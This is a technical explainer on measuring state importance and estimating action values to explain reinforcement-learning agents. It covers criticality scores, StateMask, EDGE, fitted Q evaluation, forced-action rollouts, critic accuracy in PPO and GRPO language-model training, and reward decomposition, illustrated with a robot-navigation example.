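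These results are worrying for a dashboard that uses entropy, because it typically errs by leaving out critical states and including unnecessary ones. Users may not notice these errors, and those who do are likely to blame the robot, because Huang and colleagues intend a missing critical state as a sign that the policy hasn't learned something fundamental about the task. If the stairwell is missing from the list, a user could conclude that the robot doesn't know about the danger, even though it avoids the stairs perfectly.

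The second study used two policies for a simulated motorway, one trained for 10,000 rounds and the other for 3,000. They crashed at similar rates, once every 700 and 640 time steps respectively, but the less trained policy failed in a few simple traffic situations. For each policy, the researchers recorded 10,000 time steps and scored how critical each state was using the critic's action values, with the steering range divided into 200 actions. They then sorted the most critical 10% into ten clusters of similar states and showed the most critical state from each.

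Each of the 60 participants judged both policies after seeing their critical states, randomly chosen states or a one-minute recording. Only the group that saw critical states was significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy (p = 0.001). That group also tended to rate the better policy higher on questions about trust, but not significantly.

Both research teams therefore have evidence that showing people important states can help, but all the states that came from trained agents were selected using action values. HIGHLIGHTS could also use a score based on log-probabilities, but it would take another study to find out whether its summaries would be equally helpful.

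### Measuring the loss directly

Grushin and colleagues define true criticality as the quantity an importance score is supposed to predict. At a given moment, it is the expected return if the agent follows its policy, minus the expected return if the agent takes n random actions in a row before returning to its policy. It is measured in units of reward and requires neither action values nor entropy.

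For n = 1, true criticality is V(s) minus the mean of Q(s,a), because the expected return of one random action is the mean action value. At the junction, this is 9.73 − 7 = 2.73 for the policy-based robot. For a robot that always takes the best action, V(s) is the best action value, so true criticality equals Huang and colleagues' score, which is 3 at the junction.

Longer sequences are harder because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. With three actions and 16 steps, there are 43 million. Grushin and colleagues therefore use a sample:

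1. Run the agent up to the chosen moment and save the state of the simulator.
2. Let the policy continue and add up the discounted rewards.
3. Return to the saved state, take n random actions, let the policy continue and add up the rewards again.
4. Repeat step 3 until the average is precise enough, then subtract it from the result of step 2.

The runs can stop before the game ends. If the rewards are similar over time, stopping after h time steps misses about γʰ of the difference. With γ = 0.9, 29 time steps are enough to keep this share below 5%. In a random environment, step 2 also needs repeated runs.

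Measuring true criticality this way is far too slow for live use, so Grushin and colleagues link it to a proxy, a score that takes almost no time to compute. For A3C, an actor-critic method, the proxy is the range of log-probabilities. For APE-X, a version of DQN, it is the range of action values. They measure both the proxy and the true criticality at 1,000 moments and, for each level of the proxy, find an upper limit on the loss that holds in 95% of cases. They use these limits to calculate a safety margin, the number of random actions in a row that the agent can take without losing more than a chosen amount of reward.

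Safety margins can avoid the problem of scale for policy-based agents because calibration replaces assumptions about α, convergence and the network with measurements. A dashboard could display "four random actions here would probably reduce reward by less than 1 unit" even if α is unknown. This estimate holds only for the policy and environment the developer measured.

Grushin and colleagues tested the method on Pong and Beamrider, a shooting game. They calculated the 95% limits from one part of the data and checked them on 200 other moments. The limits held in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the game, agent and number of random actions. In Beamrider, with a tolerated loss of 1 unit, the A3C agent's safety margin averaged 9.2 actions over the whole game but only 2.5 actions one step before it died.

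The proxy was much less accurate. In Pong, the A3C agent won almost every point, but the range of its log-probabilities underestimated how much some decisions mattered. A policy can therefore perform very well and still produce poor importance scores. These errors make the safety margins smaller than necessary, so harmless situations look dangerous.

Just before the A3C agent died in Beamrider, its proxy was among the highest 5% of all values in 47% of cases, compared with 22% for the APE-X agent. The two scores came from different agents with different training, so this difference is not evidence that log-probabilities are better than action values. Grushin and colleagues suggest that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent almost half of the losses. But no human supervised the agents in this experiment, and a warning one step before death may come too late.

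True criticality can also miss serious mistakes. Suppose the robot at the stairwell has wrongly learned to always drive down the stairs. Following the policy is then worth −100, while a random action is worth −26.7 on average, so the criticality is −73.3. The decision therefore looks unimportant, even though the robot is about to make its worst mistake. Grushin and colleagues found that the proxy is often high in such cases, because the policy has learned to act decisively in similar situations where its action is correct.

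### Masking decisions

StateMask, by Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, learns which decisions do not matter. It adds a second network, the mask, which looks at each state and decides whether the agent may act as usual or must take a random action. The mask trains by a variant of PPO with the objective

minimise |η(π) − η(π̄)|

Here η(π̄) is the original agent's expected total reward and η(π) is that of the agent with the mask. The mask must also randomise at least a certain share of the decisions, since it could otherwise preserve the reward by never randomising. After training, the importance of a state is the probability that the mask keeps the agent's own action there. In the hall, the mask can randomise the robot's action with almost no loss of reward. At the stairwell, a random action would be disastrous one time in three, so the mask has to keep the robot's own action.

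StateMask must observe the state, get actions from the policy and run the environment. It does not need the agent's action values, probabilities or critic, so it works for a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread. In ten environments, the masked agents' total reward differed from the original agents' by 5% on average and 15% at most. *RICE* (2024), a method for improving agents whose training has stalled, uses StateMask to find the critical steps.

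To compare importance scores, Cheng and colleagues forced agents to take random actions at the 10% of steps that each method rated most important. In Pong, the agent's win rate fell by 85 percentage points with StateMask, by 36 with a score equal to the best action value minus the average, and by only 0.4 with a baseline called "Value-max". The paper cites HIGHLIGHTS for this baseline, but Value-max ranks states by their value, V(s), not by the gap between action values. A state can be valuable even if the agent's choice of action there doesn't matter, so Value-max's poor result is weak evidence of how well HIGHLIGHTS would do.

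The comparison also favours StateMask, because its mask is trained on almost the same quantity that the test measures, the effect of random actions on the reward. Grushin and colleagues add that tests of this kind detect only false positives, where a supposedly important state turns out not to matter. They would not show that a method had missed an important state, such as the stairwell.

In a survey of 41 people, 71% preferred StateMask's explanations of a near-optimal agent, and 59% preferred its explanations of a weaker agent. Participants chose the explanation that best matched their intuition, so the survey did not measure how faithful the explanations were.

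Cheng and colleagues also mention that the mask can miss important decisions when their effects on reward cancel out. If a random action would lose 5 units of reward in one state and gain 5 in another, the mask can randomise both without changing the total, so both decisions look unimportant. This is most likely with a flawed policy, which is also when a developer most needs the explanation.

### Predicting the result from recordings

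*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) needs even less access to the agent, using only recorded states, actions and rewards. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, turns each episode into a series of numbers. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that can account for how similar two inputs are, then links related steps and related episodes. Finally, a linear model predicts the episode's final reward, and the weight it gives each step is that step's importance.

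In the standard version, these weights are the same for every episode, so step 50 has the same importance in every game. This can work if games start from similar positions and develop similarly. Guo and colleagues also describe a version whose weights vary by episode.

One test of EDGE forced the agent to take random actions at the 30 steps the method most often rated as important. In Pong, the agent's win rate fell by 65 percentage points, compared with 20 to 30 points for four other methods that predict the reward from recordings. In two games with simulated humanoid robots, the drop was only about 1 to 2 points larger with EDGE than with the other methods.

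A step can help predict the result even if the agent's choice at that step didn't matter. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, when the agent missed the ball. These steps predict the loss very well, but by then the ball may have been out of reach whatever the agent did. In that case, the mistake that put the paddle in the wrong place came earlier, and the true criticality of the final steps would be close to zero because a random action there would change nothing.

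*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, 2023) takes a similar approach with even less information. The method learns to predict returns from videos of episodes, then masks parts of the input to find the states that most affect the prediction. It also works with any agent, and has the same difficulty distinguishing states that cause a return from states that only indicate it.

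### Choosing states for other explanations

Importance scores can also focus other explanation methods on the states that matter most. VIPER, by Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, trains a decision tree to imitate a policy network, giving more weight to training states with a large gap between action values. As a result, a small tree tends to make its mistakes where the choice of action matters little, as in the hall, rather than at the stairwell.

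For a policy-gradient agent, this calculation can use log-probabilities instead of action values, as Dpic does. The same reservation applies, because uneven training can make the tree use its few rules on harmless states. An unknown α does not change the tree as long as it is constant.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* introduces EARL, a software library that uses an importance score to choose which decisions to explain with counterfactuals. Counterfactuals are similar situations where the agent would act differently. The researchers tested EARL on a PPO agent that moves bicycles between five stations of a simulated bike-sharing system. From 306 recorded states, they selected 100 with a large difference between choosing the best and the worst action, an idea they took from HIGHLIGHTS.

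For a PPO agent, that description could refer to a gap in probabilities, log-probabilities or separately estimated action values. Anyone repeating the selection would first have to settle which one to use, because raw probabilities can rank a stairwell below an empty hall. The number of actions matters too. Each action combines a source station, a destination and a number of bicycles, giving about 250 possible actions, and the worst may be a transfer that the agent would never choose.

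## Estimating action values for a trained policy

When a developer cannot get action values in reward units from a policy's probabilities, the options are to read them from a Q critic left over from training, look one step ahead with a V critic, simulate each action many times, or train a new Q network on recorded data.

### Current policy or optimal play

"The value of turning right" can mean two things. The action values defined at the start assume that the robot follows its current policy after the turn. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) explains that Q-learning instead tries to estimate the optimal action value, Q*, which assumes that the robot makes the best possible choices after the turn.

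Suppose that turning right at the junction gives a reward of −0.9 and leads to a lobby with two doors. One door has an action value of 14 and the other 8, but the robot hasn't learned which is better and takes each half the time. The lobby is therefore worth 11 under the current policy, and with γ = 0.9 turning right is worth −0.9 + 0.9 × 11 = 9. If the robot always took the better door, turning right would be worth −0.9 + 0.9 × 14 = 11.7. Turning left is worth 10 in both cases, so it is better than turning right by 1 under the current policy but worse by 1.7 under the optimal policy.

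A user who asks what would have happened if the robot had turned right needs the action's value under the current policy, while a developer who asks whether more training could make the right turn worthwhile needs its optimal value. A dashboard should label which value it shows, because the notation doesn't always make this clear. For example, Huang and colleagues write Qπ in their definition of critical states, but the formula takes the maximum over the next action, which gives the optimal value. In practice, they use a SAC critic, which estimates values under the current policy.

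### Reading a Q critic

If the developer has saved a SAC agent's critic, estimating an action value takes one pass through a network. However, SAC has more than one critic to choose from. *SACn* (2025) lists five networks: the policy, two critics, and two target networks, which are slowly updated copies of the critics that stabilise training. Haarnoja and colleagues train the two critics independently and update the policy using the lower of their estimates, because the estimates otherwise tend to be too high.

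Selecting the highest of several noisy estimates causes overestimation. If three actions are all worth 10 and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 10.85. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) simulated this effect by adding noise to the values used in training targets. When the targets took the maximum, the estimates converged above the optimal values. SAC's targets instead use an action drawn from the policy, but the policy learns to prefer actions whose values the critic overestimates. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) attributes overestimation in such methods to uncertainty in the targets.

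Taking the lower of two estimates has the opposite effect, as *Edge Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (2024) points out. With the same errors as above, the lower of two estimates of one action is 0.56 too low on average. A bias shared by all actions cancels when the dashboard subtracts one value from another, but two critics rarely err by the same amount on every action:

| Estimate | Left | Right | Gap |
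|---|---|---|---|
| First critic | 10.4 | 9.0 | 1.4 |
| Second critic | 9.4 | 9.3 | 0.1 |
| Lower of the two | 9.4 | 9.0 | 0.4 |
| Average of the two | 9.9 | 9.15 | 0.75 |

The average of the critics' estimates is the more natural choice for an explanation, because the lower estimate is deliberately pessimistic to protect training. If the critics disagree by as much as the gap between the actions' estimated values, the dashboard should not present that gap as a fact.

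SAC's values also include future entropy. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) gives the critic's training target as

r + γ[Q(s′,a′) − α log π(a′|s′)]

where a′ is an action drawn from the policy in the next state. The last term is the entropy bonus, and nobody can subtract it from a finished critic's output without knowing how random the policy will be at every later step. A developer who wants reward alone can train another critic without this term on SAC's stored experience, using the fitted Q evaluation procedure described below.

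### One-step lookahead

A PPO critic gives one value per state, but a developer can combine it with a simulator to obtain action values:

Q(s,a) = E[r + γV(s′)]

The developer restores the simulator to the junction, takes one action, records the reward and the next state, and reads the critic there. If an action can have several results, the developer repeats this and averages. Huang and colleagues mention such one-step rollouts as a way to compute critical states from a V critic. With γ = 0.9, the junction might give:

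| Action | Reward | Value of next state | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.8 | 12 | 10 |
| Right | −0.9 | 11 | 9 |
| Wait | −7.45 | 10.5 | 2 |

A learned environment model can replace the simulator if it predicts both the next state and the reward. The model's errors then add to the critic's.

A critic error that is the same in every state does not change the gaps between action values. If the critic is 5 too high everywhere, all three action values rise by 4.5. But if it overestimates only the state after the right turn by 1.2, the value of right rises to 10.08 and right appears better than left. Lookahead therefore needs a critic that ranks similar states correctly, which is harder than being roughly right on average. The developer can reduce the critic's influence by running the policy for more steps before using the critic's estimate. After ten steps, the critic's error is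 weighted by 0.35 instead of 0.9, but random events in those steps make repeated runs necessary.

The rewards and the critic must also use the same units. Many PPO implementations divide rewards by a running estimate of the standard deviation of returns, so the critic learns values in scaled units. If that estimate is 5, the critic outputs 2.4, 2.2 and 2.1 for the three next states. Adding the raw rewards to these outputs would give a gap of 0.28 between left and right instead of 1. The developer first has to multiply the critic's outputs by 5, which requires saving the scaling factor with the network.

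For language models, lookahead needs no simulator, because the next state is the text so far plus the new token. When the reward comes only at the end and there is no discounting, the value of a token equals the value of the extended text, as Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust the Critic More*. A developer with a critic can append each candidate token to the text and compare the critic's value estimates.

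### Forced-action rollouts

Rollouts estimate action values without using the critic. The developer forces one chosen action, lets the policy continue, and averages the return over many runs. This average estimates the action's value under the current policy, and the developer repeats the process for every action of interest. Grushin and colleagues use the same procedure to measure true criticality, except that they force random actions instead of a chosen one.

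*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) uses this procedure to train policies and calls it "vine" because short trajectories branch off a longer one. When few actions are available, it can try every one in a given state. The procedure requires returning the system to a chosen state, which the paper notes is typically possible only in simulation. The estimates also describe the simulated corridor, which may differ from the real one.

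The main difficulty is noise in the returns. If each action's returns have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two actions' average returns, each taken over n independent runs, has a standard error of √(2σ²/n). For a gap of Δ between the actions' values to equal two standard errors, n must be 8σ²/Δ². With σ = 20 and Δ = 1, this is 3,200 runs for each action.

Estimating the values of all three actions at the junction would take 9,600 runs. With γ = 0.9, a run has to last 44 steps before the remaining rewards have less than 1% of their original weight, so one explanation requires about 420,000 simulated steps. Explaining the 20 decisions that a developer reviews in a day would take 8.4 million steps. With this many runs, the measured gap would exceed two standard errors only about half the time, because it varies around its true value. About 6,500 runs per action would raise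 this to 80%. Large gaps need far fewer runs. For example, a gap of 8 between left and waiting reaches two standard errors after 50 runs per action.

Shared random seeds can greatly reduce the cost of comparing actions. Suppose that pedestrians cause most of the variation in returns. If the same pedestrians appear at the same times after a left turn and after a right turn, a busy day lowers both returns and mostly cancels in the difference. Statisticians call this method common random numbers. If the paired returns have a correlation of ρ, the number of runs falls to 8σ²(1 − ρ)/Δ²:

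| Correlation | Standard deviation of the difference | Runs per action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.3 | 3,200 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 0.9 | 8.9 | 320 |
| 0.99 | 2.8 | 32 |

Schulman and colleagues also used shared random numbers in their rollouts. This technique requires control over the simulator's random number streams, a general condition stated in *Complexity of Zeroth- and First-order Stochastic Trust-Region Algorithms* (2024). Setting the same seed at the start may not be enough. If the policy and the pedestrians draw from one stream and the robot makes an extra draw after turning right, every later pedestrian will differ. Giving each source of randomness its own stream prevents this. The returns after the two turns may still be weakly correlated if the turns lead to different parts of the building, and a negative correlation would make shared seeds worse than independent ones.

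A developer can restore a language model's state simply by feeding it the partial text again. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) uses this to replace PPO's critic during training on mathematical problems. It generates nine continuations from each intermediate step and takes the share that reach the correct answer as the step's value.

Nine continuations are enough to improve training, where errors average out over many steps, but too few to explain a single step. If the true chance of success is about 0.5, the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.24, so only a change of about 0.47 or more could be distinguished from noise. Kazemnejad and colleagues use estimates from 256 continuations as ground truth, which would reduce the smallest distinguishable change to 0.09.

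### Fitted Q evaluation

If there is no simulator, the developer can estimate action values from recordings. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced fitted Q evaluation, which trains a Q network for a fixed policy. It requires records of the state, action, reward and next state, and the ability to query the policy in each next state. Another policy may have produced the records. For a stochastic policy, the procedure is as follows:

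1. Start with a Q network that has random weights, Q₀.
2. For each record, compute the target y = r + γ Σ π(a′|s′) Q₀(s′,a′), where the sum runs over all actions a′ in the next state.
3. Train a new network, Q₁, to predict y from the state and action.
4. Repeat with Q₁ in place of Q₀, and so on for a chosen number of rounds.

Suppose that in one record the robot turns right, receives −0.9 and arrives in the lobby. If the latest network gives the two doors values of 14 and 8, the target is −0.9 + 0.9 × 11 = 9. An older method, fitted Q iteration, uses the value of the best action in the next state, so its target would be −0.9 + 0.9 × 14 = 11.7. The methods differ mainly in which next-state value they use, and this determines whether the final network estimates values for the current policy or for optimal play.

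Each round adds one more step of future reward. With γ = 0.9, the random starting values have less than 1% of their weight after 44 rounds, but with γ = 0.99 this takes about 460 rounds. The trained network gives values for any state with very little computation, whereas rollouts must be run again for each decision. The developer can also rerun the procedure with a single reward component instead of the total reward.

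Le and colleagues found that their method, fitted Q evaluation, outperformed other popular techniques for estimating a policy's performance from recordings, especially when states had many dimensions. Later results were less favourable. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used the method to score 20 policies on each of 32 tasks. The correlation between estimated and actual returns averaged only 0.01, rising to 0.37 when a penalty on overestimated values was added. The paper attributes the poor estimates to "wild extrapolation" from limited data. An explainer usually has an easier task than these tests, because they can often record the policy they need to explain. But the tests compared whole policies, and estimating the difference in value between two actions in one state may be even harder.

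### Actions with almost no data

People who ask "why not that action?" usually mean an action the policy avoids, such as waiting at the junction, which has a probability of 0.0002. Recordings of 10,000 visits contain about two examples of it. If returns have a standard deviation of 20, the average of two returns has a standard error of 14, which is larger than the gap of 8 that the developer wants to measure. Recordings of a well-trained robot at the stairwell will contain no examples of it driving down the stairs.

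A Q network still outputs a value for actions the policy rarely takes. It extrapolates that value from other actions and other places, and the result looks no different from a value based on thousands of examples. The usual checks won't reveal the problem, because rare actions barely affect the average over the policy's actions. If the robot waits with probability 0.0002 and the network's value for waiting is wrong by 50, the average changes by only 0.0002 × 50 = 0.01. Fitted Q evaluation could therefore predict the robot's overall return almost perfectly, even though its value for waiting is too inaccurate to explain why the robot didn't wait.

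SAC's critic has the same weakness, although its stored experience may include more varied actions from early in training. One-step lookahead measures the immediate result of the unusual action, but then relies on the V critic's estimate for a state the robot may never have reached during training. Forced-action rollouts are the most reliable choice for this question because they create the missing data.

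Without a simulator that can restore states, the developer can record extra runs in which the robot occasionally acts at random. Fitted Q evaluation can use these records without treating the random actions as part of the policy, because its targets use the policy's own probabilities for later actions. It is acceptable for the robot to try waiting in a corridor, but not for a real robot to try random actions beside a stairwell. The dashboard should show "no data" for actions that are too dangerous to try.

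### How accurate critics are

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) studied PPO and a related method, Trust Region Policy Optimization. On Walker2d, a task with a simulated two-legged robot, the critics predicted their training targets well, even on unseen data, but their values were off by about 50% from the true ones. Each target combines the critic's own earlier prediction with an advantage estimate, so a critic can match its targets without matching the returns.

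These critics were still useful for training, as agents trained without one earned almost ten times less reward. Marchesini and Amato (2023), in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, also report that value networks get stuck in local optima and fit the actual returns poorly. They improved the predictions by searching among slightly altered copies of the network.

A lookahead can rank two actions wrongly, and an average error of 50% doesn't measure how often that happens. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested ranking directly with a language model of 7 billion parameters. They sampled five possible next steps from the same point in a solution and checked whether PPO's critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, the critic did little better than the 20% expected by chance. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution, possibly because later steps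 looked less like its training data.

The same critics had scored well, between 0.7 and 0.9, on explained variance, a standard measure that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than a constant. *EasyPPO* (2026) uses this measure to track critics that become unstable when returns differ widely between prompts. But a critic can score well by predicting only how easy each problem is. If a model solves half of its problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, a critic that outputs 0.95 at every step of an easy problem and 0.05 at every step of a hard one has an explained variance of 0.81, even though its outputs don't show which steps were good.

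Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) observed much the same pattern in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* and named it "value flattening". Values estimated from repeated continuations jumped sharply within an answer, while the critic's predictions stayed nearly flat. The problem also appeared outside text, in FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid with holes. The critic's values became smoother and less accurate as the grid grew.

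Part of their explanation comes from the training loss. Every position in an answer has the same target, the final reward R, so for predictions vₜ with mean v̄ the average squared error over T positions splits into two terms:

(1/T) Σ(vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ(vₜ − v̄)²

The second term penalises variation within the answer. If R is 1, predictions of 0.2 and 0.8 give an error of 0.34, while two predictions of 0.5 give 0.25. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the true values would still minimise the loss over all answers, so this penalty alone doesn't force the values to be flat. The other cause they identify is that neighbouring texts differ by one token and produce almost the same update. Training the critic on only three well-separated positions per answer reduced its error by 11% to 36%, depending on the position in the answer.

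Another possible cause is that the critic lags behind the policy. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) describes critic training as a tracking problem, because the correct values change whenever the policy does. A developer could remove this lag by freezing the finished policy and training the critic further.

Results in *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggest that training a critic on a frozen policy may not be enough to estimate action values accurately. They tested whether the critic could predict if the chance of success rose or fell between two points in an answer. During ordinary PPO training, its accuracy fell from 50.34% to 45.91%. When they froze the policy and trained a standard critic, accuracy was still about 50.5%. Their own critic, which adds up a contribution from each token, reached 52.7%, or 53.9% for the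 changes they could measure more clearly. Training with it raised two models' average scores on mathematical problems by 7.0 and 8.4 points, but a dashboard that used it to mark good and bad steps would be wrong almost half the time.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considered using the critic's value as a measure of the model's confidence in each part of an answer, which is close to using it for explanation. In preliminary experiments, the value did not fall at the step where an error occurred, even when the error later led to a contradiction, so a tool that highlighted drops in value would have missed the error.

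Wen and colleagues show that a critic can be more reliable under favourable conditions. Their critic is the language model itself, prompted to output a value between 0 and 1 and given a correct solution when one is available. It evaluates chunks of up to 10,000 tokens, and training uses its values only for problems where its recent error was small. On 256 such problems, its error at the starting point averaged 0.211. Averaging the values at the ends of 16 continuations reduced the error to 0.065, although some continuations had finished, and for those the average used the true reward.

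Comparisons between continuations matter more for explanations. On these, the critic's advantages correlated at 0.388 with advantages based on the final rewards. Noise lowers this figure because each reward came from a single run. Training with chunks of 2,000 tokens peaked at a lower score. The result therefore supports using a critic to compare long passages on problems where someone has checked the critic, but gives little reason to trust it on single tokens.

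### Training without a critic

Many language models have no critic to supply value estimates. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) generates several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. If 2 of 8 answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Some versions also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, even when the reasoning is sound until a final arithmetic error. The average reward estimates the value of the question before the model has written anything, and training produces no value estimates for later points in the answer.

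According to Wen and colleagues, GRPO and methods derived from it dominate reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. One attraction of GRPO is that it saves memory by not training a critic. Kazemnejad and colleagues calculate that a critic for a model with 7 billion parameters needs 112 GB during training.

A developer can train a critic for the finished model by generating answers and teaching a network to predict their final rewards from partial texts. Rollouts are safer because standard critics are poor at distinguishing the steps within an answer, but they require a lot of computation. Comparing five candidates at each of 20 steps, with 256 continuations per candidate, takes 25,600 continuations to explain one answer.

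Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps hardly change the chance of success, so the developer can save work by screening every step with a few continuations and examining only those with large apparent changes. The second stage needs fresh continuations because some steps pass the screening by luck, and reusing the same samples would exaggerate their effect.

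## Explaining by reward components and expected outcomes

An action value does not show which parts of the reward it comes from or when that reward will arrive. Some explanation methods therefore split the value by reward component or by time, and others convert it into a probability of success. Researchers developed most of these methods for agents that learn action values, so the methods need changes to work with policy-based agents.

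### Comparing two actions by component

In reward decomposition, which Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed as an explanation method in 2019, each reward component c has its own action-value function, Q_c. To explain why the agent took action a rather than action b, the method subtracts the values component by component:

Δ_c = Q_c(s,a) − Q_c(s,b)

Suppose the junction robot's reward is the sum of a speed term and a safety term:

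| Component | Left | Right | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| Safety | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 1 |

Turning left earns 3 fewer units of speed reward and 4 more units of safety reward. The total difference of 1 does not show this trade-off between two larger amounts.

A full list of differences becomes hard to read when there are many components. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it to a minimal sufficient explanation, which has two parts. The first is the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. The second is the smallest set of disadvantages that together would outweigh those advantages if the weakest advantage were removed.

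Suppose a designer splits the junction robot's reward into five components, and left's advantage over right is 3 for collisions, 1 for near misses, 0.5 for noise, −3.2 for speed and −0.3 for battery use. The disadvantages add up to 3.5. Collisions alone do not outweigh them, but collisions and near misses together give 4. Without near misses, only 3 would remain, less than the 3.2 lost on speed alone. The explanation is therefore that left's advantages in collisions and near misses outweigh its loss of speed. It leaves out noise and battery use.

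A stochastic policy can choose an action that has no sufficient explanation. The junction robot turns right about 27% of the time, and a user may ask why. Turning right gains 3 in speed but loses 4 in safety, so no set of advantages outweighs the disadvantages, as a sufficient explanation requires. A dashboard should then report that the robot drew a less likely action at random, rather than list the benefits of turning right as if they explained the choice.

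### Why probabilities do not split

Action values split because expectations add up. If the reward is a weighted sum of components, the expected return is the same weighted sum of the components' expected returns:

Q(s,a) = Σ_c w_c Q_c(s,a)

State values and advantages can be split by reward component in the same way. When the robot's action probabilities are (0.731, 0.269, 0.0002), its state value of 9.73 is the sum of 3.81 for speed and 5.92 for safety. The advantage of turning left is −0.81 for speed and 1.08 for safety, which add up to 0.27.

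Probabilities combine by multiplication instead. With α = 1, a softmax over the speed values alone gives (0.047, 0.950, 0.002), and a softmax over the safety values alone gives (0.976, 0.018, 0.007). Multiplying these action by action and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the robot's actual probabilities. Different speed and safety values can produce the same probabilities, so splitting the probabilities into speed and safety parts requires the component rewards.

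### One critic output per component

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, adapt actor-critic methods in three steps:

1. Give the Q critic one output for each reward component.
2. Train each output with the usual update, but use that component's reward.
3. Add up the weighted outputs to obtain the total value, and use it to improve the policy as before.

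SAC-D, a version of SAC, treats the entropy bonus as an extra component. An ordinary SAC critic's outputs mix reward with the bonus for future randomness. With a SAC-D critic, a developer can leave out the entropy output and show only the rewards.

A simple version of SAC-D performed worse than SAC, partly because it took the lower of two critics' estimates for each component separately. Suppose one critic estimates the value of a left turn as 3.4 for speed and 6.2 for safety, a total of 9.6, and the other estimates 2.8 and 7.1, a total of 9.9. Taking the lower number for each component gives 2.8 + 6.2 = 9.0, which is lower than either critic's total. SAC-D instead uses both numbers from the critic with the lower total. A second change, called CAGrad, adjusts the training step when the components' gradients conflict.

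Across eight simulated control tasks, SAC-D with both changes scored slightly higher than SAC overall, although its results varied more. It did significantly better on a two-legged walker with obstacles. Without CAGrad, SAC-D did worse than the other methods on Ant, a four-legged robot task where episodes rarely ended early, which caused large errors in the component values. Splitting the critic therefore doesn't have to reduce performance, but the developer has to check whether it does.

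### Which component influenced the action

A large component value does not show that the component affected the decision. If safety contributes 50 whichever way the robot steers, it cannot favour one direction. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore measure a component's influence by how much the policy's next improvement step would change without it:

I_c(s) = λ ‖∇ₐQ(s,a) − ∇ₐQ₋c(s,a)‖

Here Q₋c is the total value without component c, ∇ₐ is the slope with respect to the action, and λ is the step size. The totals with and without c differ only by c's weighted value, so c's influence is the steepness of that weighted value at the chosen action. Dividing each component's influence by the sum of all the influences gives its share.

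These shares can mislead when the robot steers at the exact angle where the total value peaks, because the slopes of all the components cancel out there. With only speed and safety, the two slopes must be equal and opposite, so each component has a share of 50% regardless of its importance to the designer. With more components, none can exceed 50% at the peak. The measure is more informative when there are several components or when the robot is still learning.

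For discrete actions, MacGlashan and colleagues suggest measuring a component's influence by a distance between probability distributions. At the junction, removing safety from the softmax would move 68% of the probability to other actions, while removing speed would move 25%, so safety has more influence on the robot's choice.

The researchers used these tools to find faults in agents. On the walker with obstacles, the reward for moving forward usually had more influence than the penalty for falling, but the penalty had more influence when the robot was about to fall into a pit. The same happened when the robot got stuck, which suggested that it had learned to stand still rather than risk a fall.

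The fall penalty also dominated early in training, when the robot hardly moved and its forward values were close to zero. MacGlashan and colleagues suspected that the penalty was discouraging exploration. When they started its weight at 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1, the robot made significantly more forward progress early in training.

In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, comparing each component's predicted return with the return the agent actually earned showed that the landing prediction stayed flat after touchdown, even as the reward got closer. The simulator waited many steps before giving this reward, and the agent's observations did not include how long the craft had been still. Adding this information improved the prediction. The predicted values for the crash penalty also drifted above zero, which is impossible for a penalty. Forcing them to stay negative made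 them easier to interpret but did not improve the agent's performance.

These examples are for developers and don't test whether explanations help users. SAC-D also learned good policies in both environments without any of the remedies. But an undivided critic would have hidden the errors, because a mistake in the landing value can go unnoticed when that value is added to eight other components.

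### Components for PPO and for finished policies

MacGlashan and colleagues note that state values can be split as well, but they concentrate on Q critics and test only versions of SAC. Applying the same idea to PPO means giving its V critic one output per component. The simplest advantage estimate then splits exactly:

Â_c = r_c + γV_c(s′) − V_c(s)

Suppose the junction robot turns left. It receives −0.6 for speed and −0.2 for safety. The current state is worth 3.81 for speed and 5.92 for safety, and the next state is worth 4 for speed and 8 for safety. With γ = 0.9, the speed advantage estimate is −0.6 + 3.6 − 3.81 = −0.81 and the safety estimate is −0.2 + 7.2 − 5.92 = 1.08. PPO's longer advantage estimates are weighted sums of such terms, so they also split into speed and safety parts. However, if two components earn 0.8 and 0.7 and the program clips the total from 1.5 to 1, the components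 no longer add up to the reward the agent trained on.

The developer can use this critic to explain only the turn the robot took. To compare that turn with a right turn, the developer needs a one-step lookahead in a simulator or an environment model. MacGlashan and colleagues' influence measure needs a Q critic, because a state value has no slope with respect to the action.

A developer can also add the split after training, provided that the reward program can report each component separately:

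| Source of component values | What it needs | Covers actions the robot did not take |
|---|---|---|
| Q critic with an output per component | Training with separate component rewards | Yes |
| V critic with an output per component | Training with separate component rewards | Only with lookahead |
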